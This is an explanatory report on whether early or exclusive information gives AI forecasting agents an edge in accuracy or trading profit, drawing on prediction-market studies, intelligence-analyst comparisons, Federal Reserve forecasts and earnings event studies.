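# Does privileged information give AI forecasting agents a predictive or trading edge?

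## What counts as privileged information and what counts as an edge

Privileged information is anything relevant to an outcome that most other forecasters or traders do not have. For example, a company's accountants know its quarterly profit in the days before the company publishes it. Economists have long studied whether such information helps people forecast better or trade at a profit. The same question now applies to AI agents, which are language models (the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude) that developers set up to make forecasts or place trades on their own.

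A trader who reads tomorrow's front page today can still lose money, as about half the players did in the experiment reported in Elm Wealth's *When a Crystal Ball Isn’t Enough to Make You Rich* (2024). Prices may move the opposite way from what the news suggested, or the trader may bet so much that one bad day wipes out the gains of many good ones.

### Earlier facts, exclusive facts and better reading

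An AI system could have an edge over other forecasters because it gets a fact earlier, gets a fact others never see, or draws better conclusions from facts everyone has.

Elm Wealth describes a criminal case that illustrates early information. A group of traders bought company earnings announcements from hackers who had broken into the servers of three newswire companies. The traders read the figures before their release, but their advantage ended when the newswires published each announcement.

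*The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (Shimao, 2026) illustrates the other two cases with two hypothetical investors. One visits a supplier and learns that orders are unexpectedly strong, which no public record shows. This information is exclusive, and may stay so for months. The other runs a powerful AI model over public company reports and finds a subtle pattern. Strictly speaking, the second investor has no privileged information, only a better reading of public information. The distinction is easy to miss because both investors may make money and move the same share price. But a rival can copy the second investor's reading by buying an equally good model, while no amount of computing power will reveal what the first investor learned from the supplier.

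Better analysis of public information can also partly replace exclusive facts, because a model that already infers likely sales from published reports has less to learn from the supplier. Shimao tested this on two OpenAI models, GPT-5.2 and the newer GPT-6.1 Sol, by giving both the same anonymous financial data and varying a hypothetical private estimate of the company's next earnings. Across 50 cases, when the data included past share returns, the newer model's forecasts moved about 6% less in response to the private estimate than the older model's did. The difference is small and might partly reflect the newer model's greater caution about an unexplained tip.

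### Predictive edge and trading edge

A forecaster has a predictive edge if its forecasts are reliably more accurate than the best public forecast or market price. A trader has a trading edge if it makes a profit, after costs, that neither luck nor ordinary market risk explains.

Prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket make the difference easy to see. There, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not, so a price of 70 cents amounts to a public forecast of 70%. Suppose a forecasting agent researches the event thoroughly and concludes that its probability is 70%, and suppose this is exactly right. If the agent buys, it pays 70 cents for something worth 70 cents on average. Its expected profit is zero, and any fee turns that into a loss. Had the true probability been 80%, each contract would have earned 10 cents on average, a return of about 14%.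 Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, put this in general form:

expected profit = contracts bought × (true probability − price) − slippage

Slippage is the extra cost that arises because the trader's own orders push the price up.

The usual measure of accuracy makes no reference to the price. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over all the forecasts:

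Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the probability stated for event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an event with a true probability of 60%. A forecaster who says 60% can expect a score of 0.24, and one who says 100% can expect 0.40, although both think the same outcome is more likely.

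Yang and colleagues also scored AI models on 1,367 events from Kalshi, about three quarters of them in sport. GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, had a Brier score of 0.184, against 0.187 for the market price. The difference was well within the margin of error, so GPT-5 had roughly matched the price, which earns nothing even before costs. A simple strategy of betting a dollar on each contract according to GPT-5's forecasts returned only about 94 cents per dollar.

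Accuracy and profit can come apart further than this. Take an event with a true probability of 60% and a price of 50 cents. A forecaster who says 90% is less accurate than the market, yet buys for 50 cents something worth 60. The reverse happens in a three-way contest that Gu and colleagues construct:

| Outcome | Forecast | Price | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61% | 10 cents | 5% |
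| B | 39% | 89 cents | 10% |
| C | 0% | 1 cent | 85% |

The forecast is closer to the truth overall because the market price of B is so far off. But a forecaster who buys only A, which looks underpriced, pays 10 cents for something worth 5. Gu and colleagues prove that a forecaster whose forecasts score better than the market price can avoid such losses, if the market is liquid enough, by trading every outcome in proportion to the gap between forecast and price. In this example, that would mean betting heavily against B.

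In practice, few forecasters outscore the market price. ForecastBench, a running test of AI forecasters, includes questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) analyzed the benchmark's results up to August 2026 and found that 442 of 527 entries scored significantly worse than the market price, and none scored demonstrably better after a correction for the number of tests. This was a hard comparison because the benchmark scored entries against the price on the day forecasts were due but supplied them with a price ten days older.

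A forecaster can add predictive value without beating the market price. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI system that was less accurate than the consensus of liquid prediction markets, but combining the two gave more accurate forecasts than the consensus alone. The system must have picked up something the price did not reflect.

Human forecasters may have had a predictive edge over Polymarket in the US Senate elections of November 2026. According to Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026), superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) had a Brier score of 0.086 on 16 races, compared with 0.101 for Polymarket's prices (lower is better). Good Judgment sells forecasts, so it has an interest in this result, and 16 races decided in one national election are too few to show that the edge is reliable.

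### Measuring news and profit

Prices already reflect what traders expect, so only the surprise in an announcement should move them. The surprise is the announced figure minus the expected figure, usually divided by the typical size of that gap. If economists expect 150,000 new jobs, the government reports 225,000, and forecasts usually miss by 75,000, the surprise is +1. Someone who learns the figure early therefore also needs to know what other traders expect to predict how prices will move.

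Researchers measure the value of a surprise with an event study, which tracks how prices move in a short window around a piece of news. The short window leaves little time for other news to affect prices. Researchers often report the results in basis points, or hundredths of one percent, because the movements are small. A gain of 30 basis points on a $10,000 position is $30.

The simplest score for a trader is the hit rate, the share of trades where the trader predicted the direction correctly. It can mislead because it ignores the size of each gain or loss. A trader who gains 1% on each correct trade and loses 2% on each wrong one, and is right 60% of the time, loses 0.2% per trade on average.

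Leverage is the size of a position as a multiple of the trader's capital. At 20 times leverage, a 5% move against the trader wipes out all of that capital. Such moves are rare, but Elm Wealth's *Do AIs Make Good Traders, and Do They Make Good Traders Better?* (2026) counts 23 days since 2000 on which the US stock market moved by more than 5%.

The Sharpe ratio measures reward relative to risk by dividing the average return above the risk-free rate by the standard deviation of returns. A strategy that earns 10% a year more than cash, with a standard deviation of 20%, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5. If the trader doubles the leverage, both numbers roughly double and the ratio stays the same, so it helps judge the quality of the bets separately from their size.

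Neither a high return nor a high Sharpe ratio proves skill, since a rising market lifts almost everyone who holds shares. Alpha is the return left after removing what exposure to the market and to common investment styles would have earned. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026), an equal holding of 56 large US companies returned 40.1% in 2020, while a fund tracking the S&P 500 returned 17.2%. The higher return required no skill at choosing shares in 2020, because Wang's list consists of companies that are large today, and so of past winners. In Wang's 91 test runs of AI trading agents, exposure to the market and to investment styles accounted for 78% of the return in the median run.

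### From information to gain

To profit from privileged information, a trader still has to forecast both the event and the price, size the bet, trade before the price moves, and stay ahead of rivals.

Some privileged information reveals the outcome. The stolen earnings announcements, for example, contained the figures that the companies were about to publish. The supplier's order book only makes strong sales more likely, and the investor must still estimate how much more likely.

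In most markets, including those for shares and bonds, forecasting an event is a separate problem from forecasting how the price will respond. A strong jobs report can raise share prices because it is a sign of growth, or lower them because it makes higher interest rates more likely. A prediction-market contract pays out on the event itself, so a trader who holds it to the end does not need to forecast the price.

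The Kelly criterion, the classic rule for sizing a bet, maximises the long-run growth rate of wealth. If a contract costs q and the trader believes it will pay out with probability p, the rule is to stake the fraction (p − q)/(1 − q) of their wealth. At a price of 70 cents and a believed probability of 80%, that is a third of their wealth. The rule assumes that the belief is correct. If the true probability is only 70%, the trader has no edge but is still risking a third of their wealth, so practitioners often stake only a fraction of the Kelly amount.

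The size of an agent's bets can affect its returns as much as its forecasts do. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Forecasting*, replayed one archive of AI forecasts from Polymarket under several betting rules. Staking $10 on every trade with an apparent edge lost 10.7% of the money staked. Staking more where the apparent edge was larger lost 55.5%, because the largest bets went on the forecasts that differed most from the price, which were often badly wrong. Filtering out doubtful trades and staking a quarter of the Kelly amount on the rest gained 15.9%. That gain may well be luck, because it rests on 42 trades and the archive's overall Brier score was 0.329, worse than forecasting 50% every time.

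Then the trader has to act before the price adjusts. Wang tested a simple rule that bought a share after a headline about good earnings or a better outlook and bet on a fall after a bad one. When the test matched headlines to prices by calendar date, the rule earned 32.0 basis points per trade. But 178 of the headlines had come out after the market closed, so the rule was trading at prices set before the news came out. When the trades had to wait for the next morning's opening price, the same rule lost 6.7 basis points per trade. Even a trader who has the news in time moves the price with its own orders, an effect called price impact, and other traders may infer from large orders that someone has information.

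Competition reduces whatever advantage remains. In a simulated market with trained neural networks, Shimao found that the benefit of upgrading to a stronger forecasting model fell by 44% as more traders adopted one. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten relays a similar account of real trading from a start-up founder whose AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. The founder did not expect to repeat this, because his AI had already taken the easiest profits and people with similar systems were competing for the rest.

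Suppose, for illustration, that a trader must get all five of these steps right and has an 80% chance at each one, given success at the steps before it. The chance of getting all five right is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If privileged information lets the trader predict the event with certainty, that chance rises only to 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Real trading is less all-or-nothing, and a trader can repeat a small edge many times, but perfect knowledge of the event doesn't by itself improve the other four steps.

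### Two expectations about better-informed AI

Many people who follow AI forecasting expect better-informed systems to dominate. Professional forecasters have lost nearly all of their lead over AI. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by a margin far too small to distinguish from chance (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that if the trend continues, AI will transform finance first, and institutions will then hand over part of their strategic thinking. An AI system can also examine hundreds of markets a week, while a person might need hours for each. On this view, even a modest advantage grows into a large one when it is repeated across enough decisions.

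Others expect much less because they think a lack of information rarely holds back forecasters or decision-makers. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, whom Alexander quotes, predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. They think that much of the remaining error comes from chance and that people are already close to the limit. Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote a 2010 study of forecasts for sports and film revenues, makes a related argument that prediction markets in the study beat simple statistical models by only 3% to 6%. Even good forecasts may change little. Alexander, who leans towards the more ambitious view of AI forecasting, concedes that governments already pursue policies that hardly any expert supports.

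In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander tries to quantify the disagreement. He imagines a market at 50% on an event that will in fact happen, and estimates by rough analogy that the best possible AI would on average give it a probability between 54% and 62%. That estimate covers better reading of public information, not early or exclusive access to information. A limit on predictability depends on what the forecaster knows. Next month's jobs figure, for example, is uncertain to everyone except the statistics officials who have compiled it. Someone could therefore accept Kapoor and Narayanan's limit in full and still expect an AI system with privileged information to forecast better than anyone without it.

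## Whether secret information makes forecasts more accurate

Secret information improves a forecast only if it leads the forecaster to change their probability by roughly the right amount. The Brier score measures exactly how much the change and any error in its size affect accuracy, which helps explain why access to secrets has sometimes made so little difference.

### The value of a signal

Suppose an event has a 30% chance of happening, given everything that is public. A forecaster who says 30% will score 0.49 if it happens and 0.09 if it does not. The expected score is therefore 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. For any probability p, the expected score is p(1 − p).

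Now suppose the forecaster receives a signal, meaning any piece of evidence that bears on the outcome, and updates the probability to P. Nobody knows in advance what P will be, but its average must equal p. If the forecaster expected to end up higher on average, the forecast should already be higher. The expected score with the signal is therefore

E[P(1 − P)] = E[P] − E[P²] = p − (p² + Var(P)) = p(1 − p) − Var(P)

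Here E is the average over all the signals that might arrive, and Var(P) is the variance of P, its average squared distance from p. The signal lowers the expected score by Var(P).

Suppose the signal moves the 30% forecast to 60% one time in three and to 15% otherwise. These average to 30%, as they must. The variance is (1/3)(0.30²) + (2/3)(0.15²) = 0.045, so the expected score falls from 0.21 to 0.165. A signal that revealed the outcome would bring it to zero. A signal that moved the forecast to 35% or 25%, equally often, would lower it by only 0.0025. Because the formula squares each movement, a signal that moves forecasts twice as far lowers the expected score by four times as much.

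This assumes that the forecaster reads the signal correctly. A forecaster who states Q when the evidence supports P incurs an average penalty of (Q − P)². Suppose the forecaster in the example moves twice as far as the evidence warrants, to 90% on the encouraging signal and 0% on the discouraging one. The penalty is (1/3)(0.30²) + (2/3)(0.15²) = 0.045, which cancels the whole value of the signal. Anyone who overreacts by more than that would forecast better without the secret information. Underreaction does less harm, and a forecaster who moves only half as far as warranted still keeps three quarters of the benefit.

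### Intelligence analysts against outsiders

US intelligence agencies have come closest to testing this with real secrets. In 2010 they opened a prediction market on their classified network, where staff traded for points rather than money. By the time the funding ended in 2020, 4,300 people had made about 190,000 forecasts on it (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022, *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*). Over part of the same period, the agencies' research arm, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), paid several outside teams to compete at forecasting world events. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won with thousands of volunteers who had no access to classified material.

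Seth Goldstein, who managed the tournament at IARPA, and his colleagues compared the two groups in an unpublished paper of 2015, *Assessing the Accuracy of Geopolitical Forecasts from the US Intelligence Community's Prediction Market*. Both groups had forecast the same 139 questions between autumn 2013 and early summer 2014. The Good Judgment Project's best method scored 0.15 and the classified market 0.23, so the outsiders' score was 34.7% better. (The project usually scored on Brier's original scale, which runs from 0 to 2, so these figures are probably double what the formula used here would give. The percentage is the same on either scale.)

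A popular version of the result circulated long before that paper. In November 2013 the columnist David Ignatius wrote in the Washington Post that the top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average for analysts who could read intercepts. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who both work for the company that grew out of the project, point out that fewer than a fifth of the 139 questions had closed by then, so Ignatius cannot have seen the full comparison. The best method in the 2015 comparison combined forecasts from superforecasters and ordinary volunteers, and no pool consisted only of superforecasters, though many later accounts credit the win to superforecasters alone.

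The more important dispute is over what produced the gap. In a review for the consultancy Arb Research, technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb (2022), in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (the first two are usernames), argue that much of it came from the way the project combined its forecasts. The winning method gave more weight to people with better records, more expertise and more promising psychological test results, and then pushed the combined probability away from 50%. Goldstein's team picked it out after seeing the results, although several other methods came within 2% of it. The comparison looks different when the methods are set side by side:

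| How the forecasts were combined | Public sources only | Classified access |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction market | About the same as the classified market | 0.23 |
| Simple average | Clearly worse than the classified market | Not tested |
| Best weighted method | 0.15 | Not tested |

Nobody has published how the same weighting would have changed the analysts' forecasts, but technicalities and colleagues suspect it would have closed some of the gap. A remark by Tetlock, quoted in AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, supports this. He said that the project led the classified market by "25 or 30 percent" and that superforecasters were beating the project's own market by about the same margin, which would make the two markets roughly equal.

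Classified access made no visible difference when one market was compared with the other, but it may still have helped. The classified market was thinly traded, which makes prices less accurate. Christian Ruhl, who co-wrote a white paper on forecasting in government, also noted in the discussion of the Arb review that analysts tend to be specialists and that nobody knows how many were forecasting outside their own field.

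The average over 139 questions could also hide a real advantage. Suppose one question in ten had a relevant secret as good as the signal in the example above, the analysts read it perfectly, and the two groups' forecasts were otherwise identical. The analysts' average score would improve by only 0.0045. Over 139 questions, chance would typically shift the comparison by about 0.005. So the study could not have detected such an advantage, even though the analysts would have been much better informed on about 14 questions.

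How much secret information helps therefore depends heavily on the question. Warren Hatch, who heads Good Judgment, acknowledges in Popular Science's *How a US intelligence program created a team of ‘Superforecasters’* that his forecasters add little when there is not much public information, as when political decisions rest on classified data. One such question is whether a foreign government will carry out a plan it has already adopted in secret. But there is often no secret to find about whether a ceasefire will last six months, because the people who will decide may not have made up their minds.

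Written intelligence reports allow another test, because people can give a probability before and after reading one. Reports tend to use phrases such as "it is likely that", so Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, had analysts read them and estimate the probabilities the wording implied. The classified market was more accurate than the reports, and reading a report did not, on average, make the analysts' own forecasts more accurate. When readers moved their own probability in the opposite direction to the one the report implied, they tended to be right to do so. They may have taken useful facts from the report while rejecting its conclusion.

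Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports*, objects that the market's traders were volunteers, and that people who like making numerical forecasts may also be better at it. Report writers answer to their superiors for what they write. He also found that the readers who were best at forecasting for themselves extracted the most accurate forecasts from the reports, with a correlation of 0.98 across five readers. The reports' low score may therefore reflect the readers' skill as much as the reports' quality. This criticism weakens the comparison between the market and the reports more than it weakens the finding that reading the reports brought no average gain.

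### The Federal Reserve's forecasts

Central banks offer a longer record. Before each meeting on interest rates, the staff of the US Federal Reserve prepare forecasts that stay confidential for about five years. Christina Romer and David Romer (2000), in *Federal Reserve Information and the Behavior of Interest Rates*, compared these with the forecasts that commercial firms were publishing at the time. They estimated the equation

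actual inflation = a + b × Fed forecast + c × private forecast + error

If private forecasters knew something useful that the Fed's staff did not, c, the weight on the private forecast, would be above zero. Romer and Romer found that c was close to 0 and b, the weight on the Fed's forecast, was close to 1 in data running to 1991. Someone who had both forecasts should therefore have ignored the private one. The Fed's staff had a clear predictive edge, and it lasted for decades.

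Romer and Romer, however, thought the Fed's edge came from the resources it devotes to forecasting, and doubted that inside knowledge of its own plans explained it. If they are right, the Fed was mostly reading public information better, and its forecasts were privileged information only for outsiders who saw them early.

Later work found that the Fed's lead shrank. Antonello D'Agostino and Karl Whelan (2008), in *Federal Reserve Information During the Great Moderation*, repeated the comparison for 1992 to 2001 and found that the Fed was still ahead only on inflation, and only over very short horizons. Edward Gamber and Julie Smith (2009), in *Are the Fed's Inflation Forecasts Still Superior to the Private Sector's?*, concluded that the Fed's inflation forecasts were still better but that the gap had narrowed considerably, particularly after 1994, when the Fed began announcing its policy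 decisions.

One explanation is that private forecasters can learn from what the Fed publishes. Another is that inflation became steadier. D'Agostino and Whelan found that both the Fed and private firms lost much of their advantage over naive benchmarks in the same decade. By the formula above, when outcomes vary little and mostly at random, any signal can account for only a small amount of variance, so the best-informed forecaster can be only slightly more accurate than the others.

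### More information and more confidence

Information can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. For *Overconfidence in Case-Study Judgments* (1965), Stuart Oskamp gave 32 people, eight of them practising clinical psychologists, the life story of a real young man in four instalments. After each instalment, they answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about him and stated how sure they were. Guessing would have produced 20% accuracy. Accuracy rose from 26% after the first instalment to 28% after the last, while average confidence rose from 33% to 53%.

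Paul Slovic reported the same pattern in 1973 with eight experienced horse-race handicappers. They chose the past-performance data they considered most useful, then predicted races with 5, 10, 20 and finally 40 items. Their accuracy stayed about level while their confidence rose steadily.

These were small studies, and Slovic's was never formally published, but later research has supported the main finding. *Effects of Amount of Information on Judgment Accuracy and Confidence* (Claire Tsai, Joshua Klayman and Reid Hastie, 2008) reports three studies in which confidence rose more than accuracy as people received more information. In one, American football fans predicted the results of college games from a growing set of statistics. *The Illusion of Knowledge* (Crystal Hall, Lynn Ariss and Alexander Todorov, 2007) describes a case in which extra information reduced accuracy. People who knew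 the names of two basketball teams as well as their statistics were more confident than people who saw only the statistics, but they predicted the winner less accurately because they gave the statistics less weight.

A decisive fact might still help. Slovic's handicappers picked their best five items first, so they judged the later ones less useful. Oskamp's judges never did much better than chance, which suggests that the life story had little bearing on the questions. The studies are about adding weak evidence to other evidence, but much secret information, such as an intercepted conversation, is also weak evidence of this kind.

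Secrecy may make the problem worse. Mark Travers, Leaf Van Boven and Charles Judd found in *The Secrecy Heuristic* (2014) that people rated the same foreign-policy information as better when they believed it had been secret. Someone who overrates a secret changes their forecast too much, and a change twice as large as the secret warrants erases the advantage of having it. Several people have proposed overrating secrets as one reason the classified market performed poorly, but no study has separated it from the other differences between the two groups.

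### AI agents with news and market prices

Researchers can run the same AI forecasting agent with and without a piece of information, which they could not do with human analysts. So far they have mostly done this with public information.

On its own, a language model knows nothing that happened after its training cutoff, the date its training data end. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, tested how well six models could forecast 3,000 Polymarket questions without a search tool or the market price. On questions that closed from the end of June 2025, four of Anthropic's Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192. A forecaster who gave every question a probability equal to the overall share of yes outcomes would have scored 0.216.

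Li and colleagues split the score using a formula that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Uncertainty is p(1 − p) for the whole question set, here 0.216. Resolution is the variance in how often events happened between groups of questions that got different forecasts, so it corresponds to Var(P). Reliability, despite its name, is the penalty for stated probabilities that do not match how often the events happened. After that penalty, the models' general knowledge improved their scores by about 0.03. This may be an overestimate, because three of the four Claude models have listed training cutoffs after June 2025 and may have remembered some outcomes. Newer versions did no better, and Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly worse than Opus 4.1. None of these models is among the strongest of late 2026.

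*AIA Forecaster*, which comes from a laboratory at the hedge fund Bridgewater, describes what happened when its developers added news and prices separately. Several copies of a language model search the news independently, each deciding what to look up next on the basis of what it has found. A supervising model then checks the points on which they disagree. When the developers withheld the price, they also blocked the main prediction-market websites. The scores below cover 76 questions from ForecastBench that originally came from prediction markets:

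| What the forecaster had | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Neither news search nor market price | 0.116 |
| Market price | 0.103 |
| News search | 0.085 |
| News search and market price | 0.075 |
| Market price repeated as the forecast | 0.096 |

News search lowered the model's score by 0.031, and seeing the price lowered it by 0.013. Having both improved the score by 0.041, slightly less than the sum, because the price already reflects much of the news. With the price but no news (second row), the model scored 0.103, which was worse than if it had repeated the price unchanged, because it mixed in its own judgment.

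Those 76 questions were few and comparatively easy for an AI system. The developers' larger set had 1,610 questions, made by taking 322 actively traded markets at five dates each. The forecaster scored 0.126, the market price 0.111, and the combination of the two mentioned earlier, with about a third of the weight on the AI forecast, 0.106. The agent's reading of public news therefore improved the score by about 0.005 over the market price alone, about a ninth of the improvement from the secret signal in the worked example.

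A live test gave a starker result, and search could not turn up the answers because the events had not yet happened. In August 2025 the developers ran the system on open markets without showing it prices. On the 64 markets that closed within days, it scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without. The score without search is far worse than it would have got by answering 50% every time. A model whose knowledge is more than a year old can be confidently wrong about who holds an office or what a company has already released. The market price scored 0.111, too close to the system's 0.100 to tell which was more accurate from so few questions.

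Earlier studies had found that search made no difference to accuracy or even reduced it. *AIA Forecaster* attributes this partly to poor searching. On 498 ForecastBench questions, a model with no search scored 0.123 (lower is better), and one that ran a few fixed queries through the weaker of two search services scored 0.122. When the model could choose its own follow-up queries on the better service, the score improved to 0.114. Both search conditions gave the model access to the same information in principle, since it was all on the internet, but they differed in whether the model found the relevant part.

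Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) survey the field in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* and find no general rule that more evidence makes language models forecast better. In one study they cite, removing the language model from several forecasting systems left accuracy unchanged or improved it. Those systems mostly predicted series of numbers, where specialised statistical models are strong. Xu and colleagues expect language models to help most when a policy announcement or an outbreak report changes the outlook before the change appears in the numbers. Early or exclusive facts would also be most valuable in those cases.

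AI agents may not overreact as people do. *AIA Forecaster* found that its models stayed too close to 50%, giving perhaps 60% to events that should have been given 85%. A formula that moves every forecast further from 50%, so that 60% becomes about 67%, improved the score on the 498 questions from 0.114 to 0.108. But other researchers, cited by Li and colleagues, found leading models overconfident on 300 questions from Kalshi. Whether models are overconfident or underconfident seems to depend on the model and the questions, and the same correction might not work for forecasts based on a secret tip rather than public news.

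No published test appears to have compared a forecasting agent's accuracy with and without real exclusive information. Shimao's experiment used hypothetical private earnings estimates and measured how far forecasts moved rather than whether they became more accurate. The closest available evidence comes from tests of news search. A model without search lacks last week's news just as it lacks secret information, so the large gains from search show that an agent can use facts it was missing. But other forecasters had already read that news, and the gains mostly brought the agent up to their level.

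A direct test would not be hard to design. A company could supply internal sales figures with a record of when it compiled them, and researchers could run the same agent on the same questions with and without the figures. A third run with irrelevant figures marked confidential would show whether the agent gives confidential information too much weight.

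## How far knowing an announcement tells you the price move

An official who sees the monthly jobs figure before publication knows only one cause of the price move that follows. Economists can measure how much that cause matters because they have records of thousands of announcements, what forecasters expected, and how prices moved just afterwards.

### The surprise regression

Researchers use the consensus forecast, usually the median in a survey of economists or company analysts, as the expected figure when they calculate the standardised surprise, S. In the earlier jobs example, S was +1.

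Next comes the price change, R, in a short window around the release. Gürkaynak, Kısacıkoğlu and Wright (2019), in *Missing Events in Event Studies*, used a window from 5 minutes before each US economic release to 15 minutes after it. With many announcements in hand, the researcher fits a straight line:

R = a + b × S + e

Here a is the average move when there is no surprise, normally close to zero, and b is the average extra move that goes with a surprise of +1. The error, e, is whatever part of the move the surprise does not account for. In data from 1992 to 2018, a surprise of +1 in the jobs figure raised the yield on five-year US government bonds by 5.3 basis points. (The yield is the yearly return a buyer earns at the bond's current price, so it rises when the price falls.)

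The R-squared summarises how well the line fits:

R² = 1 − Var(e) / Var(R)

R-squared is the share of the variance in the price move that someone who knows S in advance can predict. Because variance is in squared units, their typical error shrinks by a smaller percentage than R-squared. If a price typically moves 10 basis points around a release and R-squared is 0.35, someone who knows S will still typically be off by 10 × √0.65, or about 8 basis points. With an R-squared of 0.10, the typical error is about 9.5 basis points.

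### From R-squared to a hit rate

A trader may care less about the size of the error than about getting the direction right. If r is the correlation between the surprise and the price move (the square root of R-squared), then under some assumptions

hit rate = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

An R-squared of 0.10 corresponds to a correlation of 0.32, which would let a trader predict the direction of the price move correctly about 60% of the time. An R-squared of 0.35 raises that to about 70%. To be right 90% of the time, a trader would need an R-squared of about 0.90.

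The formula can be derived geometrically if S and R both average zero and are jointly normal, which means that any weighted sum of the two follows a bell curve. Measured in standard deviations, R equals r × S + √(1 − r²) × Z, where Z is bell-curve noise independent of S. If S and Z are the coordinates of a point, the point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre. S and R have opposite signs in two wedges of the plane, each with an angle of arccos(r). Together the wedges cover arccos(r)/π of the circle, so the hit rate is 1 − arccos(r)/π.

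The formula also assumes that the trader knows b and bets on every announcement, however small the surprise. A trader who bets only on large surprises should be right more often. With an R-squared of 0.10, the same assumptions give a 75% chance of predicting the right direction after a surprise of two standard deviations, but only 53% after a surprise of 0.25 standard deviations.

Real price moves do not follow a bell curve. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) estimates how US share-index futures responded to economic surprises from 2010 to October 2025. It reports that a few releases, notably in March 2020, produced errors about ten times the usual size. Such outliers can make the formula too pessimistic. If 100 announcements have an R-squared of 0.35, adding one unexplained move ten times the typical error lowers R-squared to 0.21 and the implied hit rate from 70% to 65%, although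 the trader has been wrong at most once more. The hit rates calculated with this formula below are therefore approximations.

### A year's earnings known in advance

The founding study of this kind looked at a year rather than 20 minutes. In 1968 the accounting researchers Ray Ball and Philip Brown asked how much an investor would have gained by knowing a company's annual earnings a year early. A textbook chapter, *Ball and Brown (1968)*, explains their method by imagining a genie who reveals, 12 months before the announcement, only whether each company's earnings will rise or fall. The investor buys the companies with rising earnings, bets against those with falling earnings, and waits for the announcement. Nobody could have done this in practice, so the return measures the value of perfect foreknowledge.

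Ball and Brown compared that return with what an investor would have earned by knowing which shares would beat the market over the year. An investor who knew the direction of earnings would have earned at least half as much. If earnings changes and returns were jointly normal, this ratio would equal their correlation, r, so a ratio of one half would correspond to an R-squared of 0.25 and a hit rate of two in three.

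However, prices had already absorbed about 85% to 90% of the earnings news by the time the annual report came out, because investors had learned much of it from interim reports and other sources. Someone who saw the figure the day before publication could have profited only from the remaining 10% to 15%, so knowing it a year ahead was worth several times more.

Ball and Brown repeated their 1968 study in *Ball and Brown (1968) after fifty years* (2019) and report that its findings consistently replicate. *A replication study of Ball and Brown (1968)* found the same link between annual earnings changes and share returns in US data for 1971 to 2011.

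### Economic announcements

Knowing an economic figure just before its release is most useful for predicting interest rates. Gürkaynak and colleagues studied 13 headline figures, including jobs, inflation and retail sales, along with the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. Surprises in these announcements explained 30% to 40% of the variance in the moves of six interest rates with different maturities. This implies that someone who knew the surprises in advance would predict the direction of the move correctly 68% to 72% of the time.

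That applies only to the 20-minute window. Over the whole day, R-squared for the same six rates fell to between 0.08 and 0.14, which corresponds to a hit rate of about 59% to 62%, because other news kept moving prices. A trader who knew the figure in advance would therefore do best to close the position within minutes.

Share prices are harder to predict. For S&P 500 futures, Gürkaynak and colleagues found an R-squared of 0.24, which implies that a trader who knew the surprise would call the direction of the move correctly 66% of the time. Even that overstates what a trader could achieve, because they let the size and sign of a surprise's effect change each calendar year and estimated each year's effect from that year's own data, which a trader in January would not yet have had.

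*Monetary Uncertainty as a Determinant of the Response of Stock Market* (2022) gives a somewhat lower figure. Surprises in five kinds of US economic announcement explained 9% to 20% of the variation in share returns around the release, which implies a hit rate of 60% to 65%. A one-standard-deviation surprise moved the market by 35% to 75% of its usual move in similar periods without an announcement. Prices reached their new level in about five minutes.

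### Company earnings

Individual companies' shares are less predictable still. *Extracting the Structure of Press Releases for Predicting Earnings Announcement Returns* (Wu, Akin and colleagues, 2025) studied 134,354 quarterly earnings announcements from 2006 to 2023. The surprise was earnings per share minus the analysts' median forecast, divided by the share price. The return was measured from the last market close before the announcement to the first close after it. A surprise one standard deviation above average went with a return about 1.6 percentage points higher, but the surprise explained only 3.3% of the variation in returns, which implies a hit rate of 56%. The same figures imply that announcement-day returns had a standard deviation of nearly 9%, so a typical surprise had a small effect compared with everything else that moved the shares.

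Trading only on very large surprises improves the odds of a profit less than the formula suggests. Kinney, Burgstahler and Martin (2002), in *Earnings Surprise "Materiality" as Measured by Stock Returns*, sorted annual earnings announcements from 1992 to 1997 by the size of the surprise and calculated how often someone who knew the surprise in advance would have made money on a single company. The highest rate for any size of surprise was 62.2%. With an R-squared of 0.033, the formula would predict 71% for a surprise of three standard deviations. That prediction is too high because returns rise steeply with small surprises and then level off, forming an S-shaped curve. Returns also vary widely among companies with equally large surprises.

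Because of this curve, a straight-line fit understates how much of the price move the surprise can predict. Wu and colleagues note that ranking surprises into ten groups, instead of using their raw size, raises R-squared.

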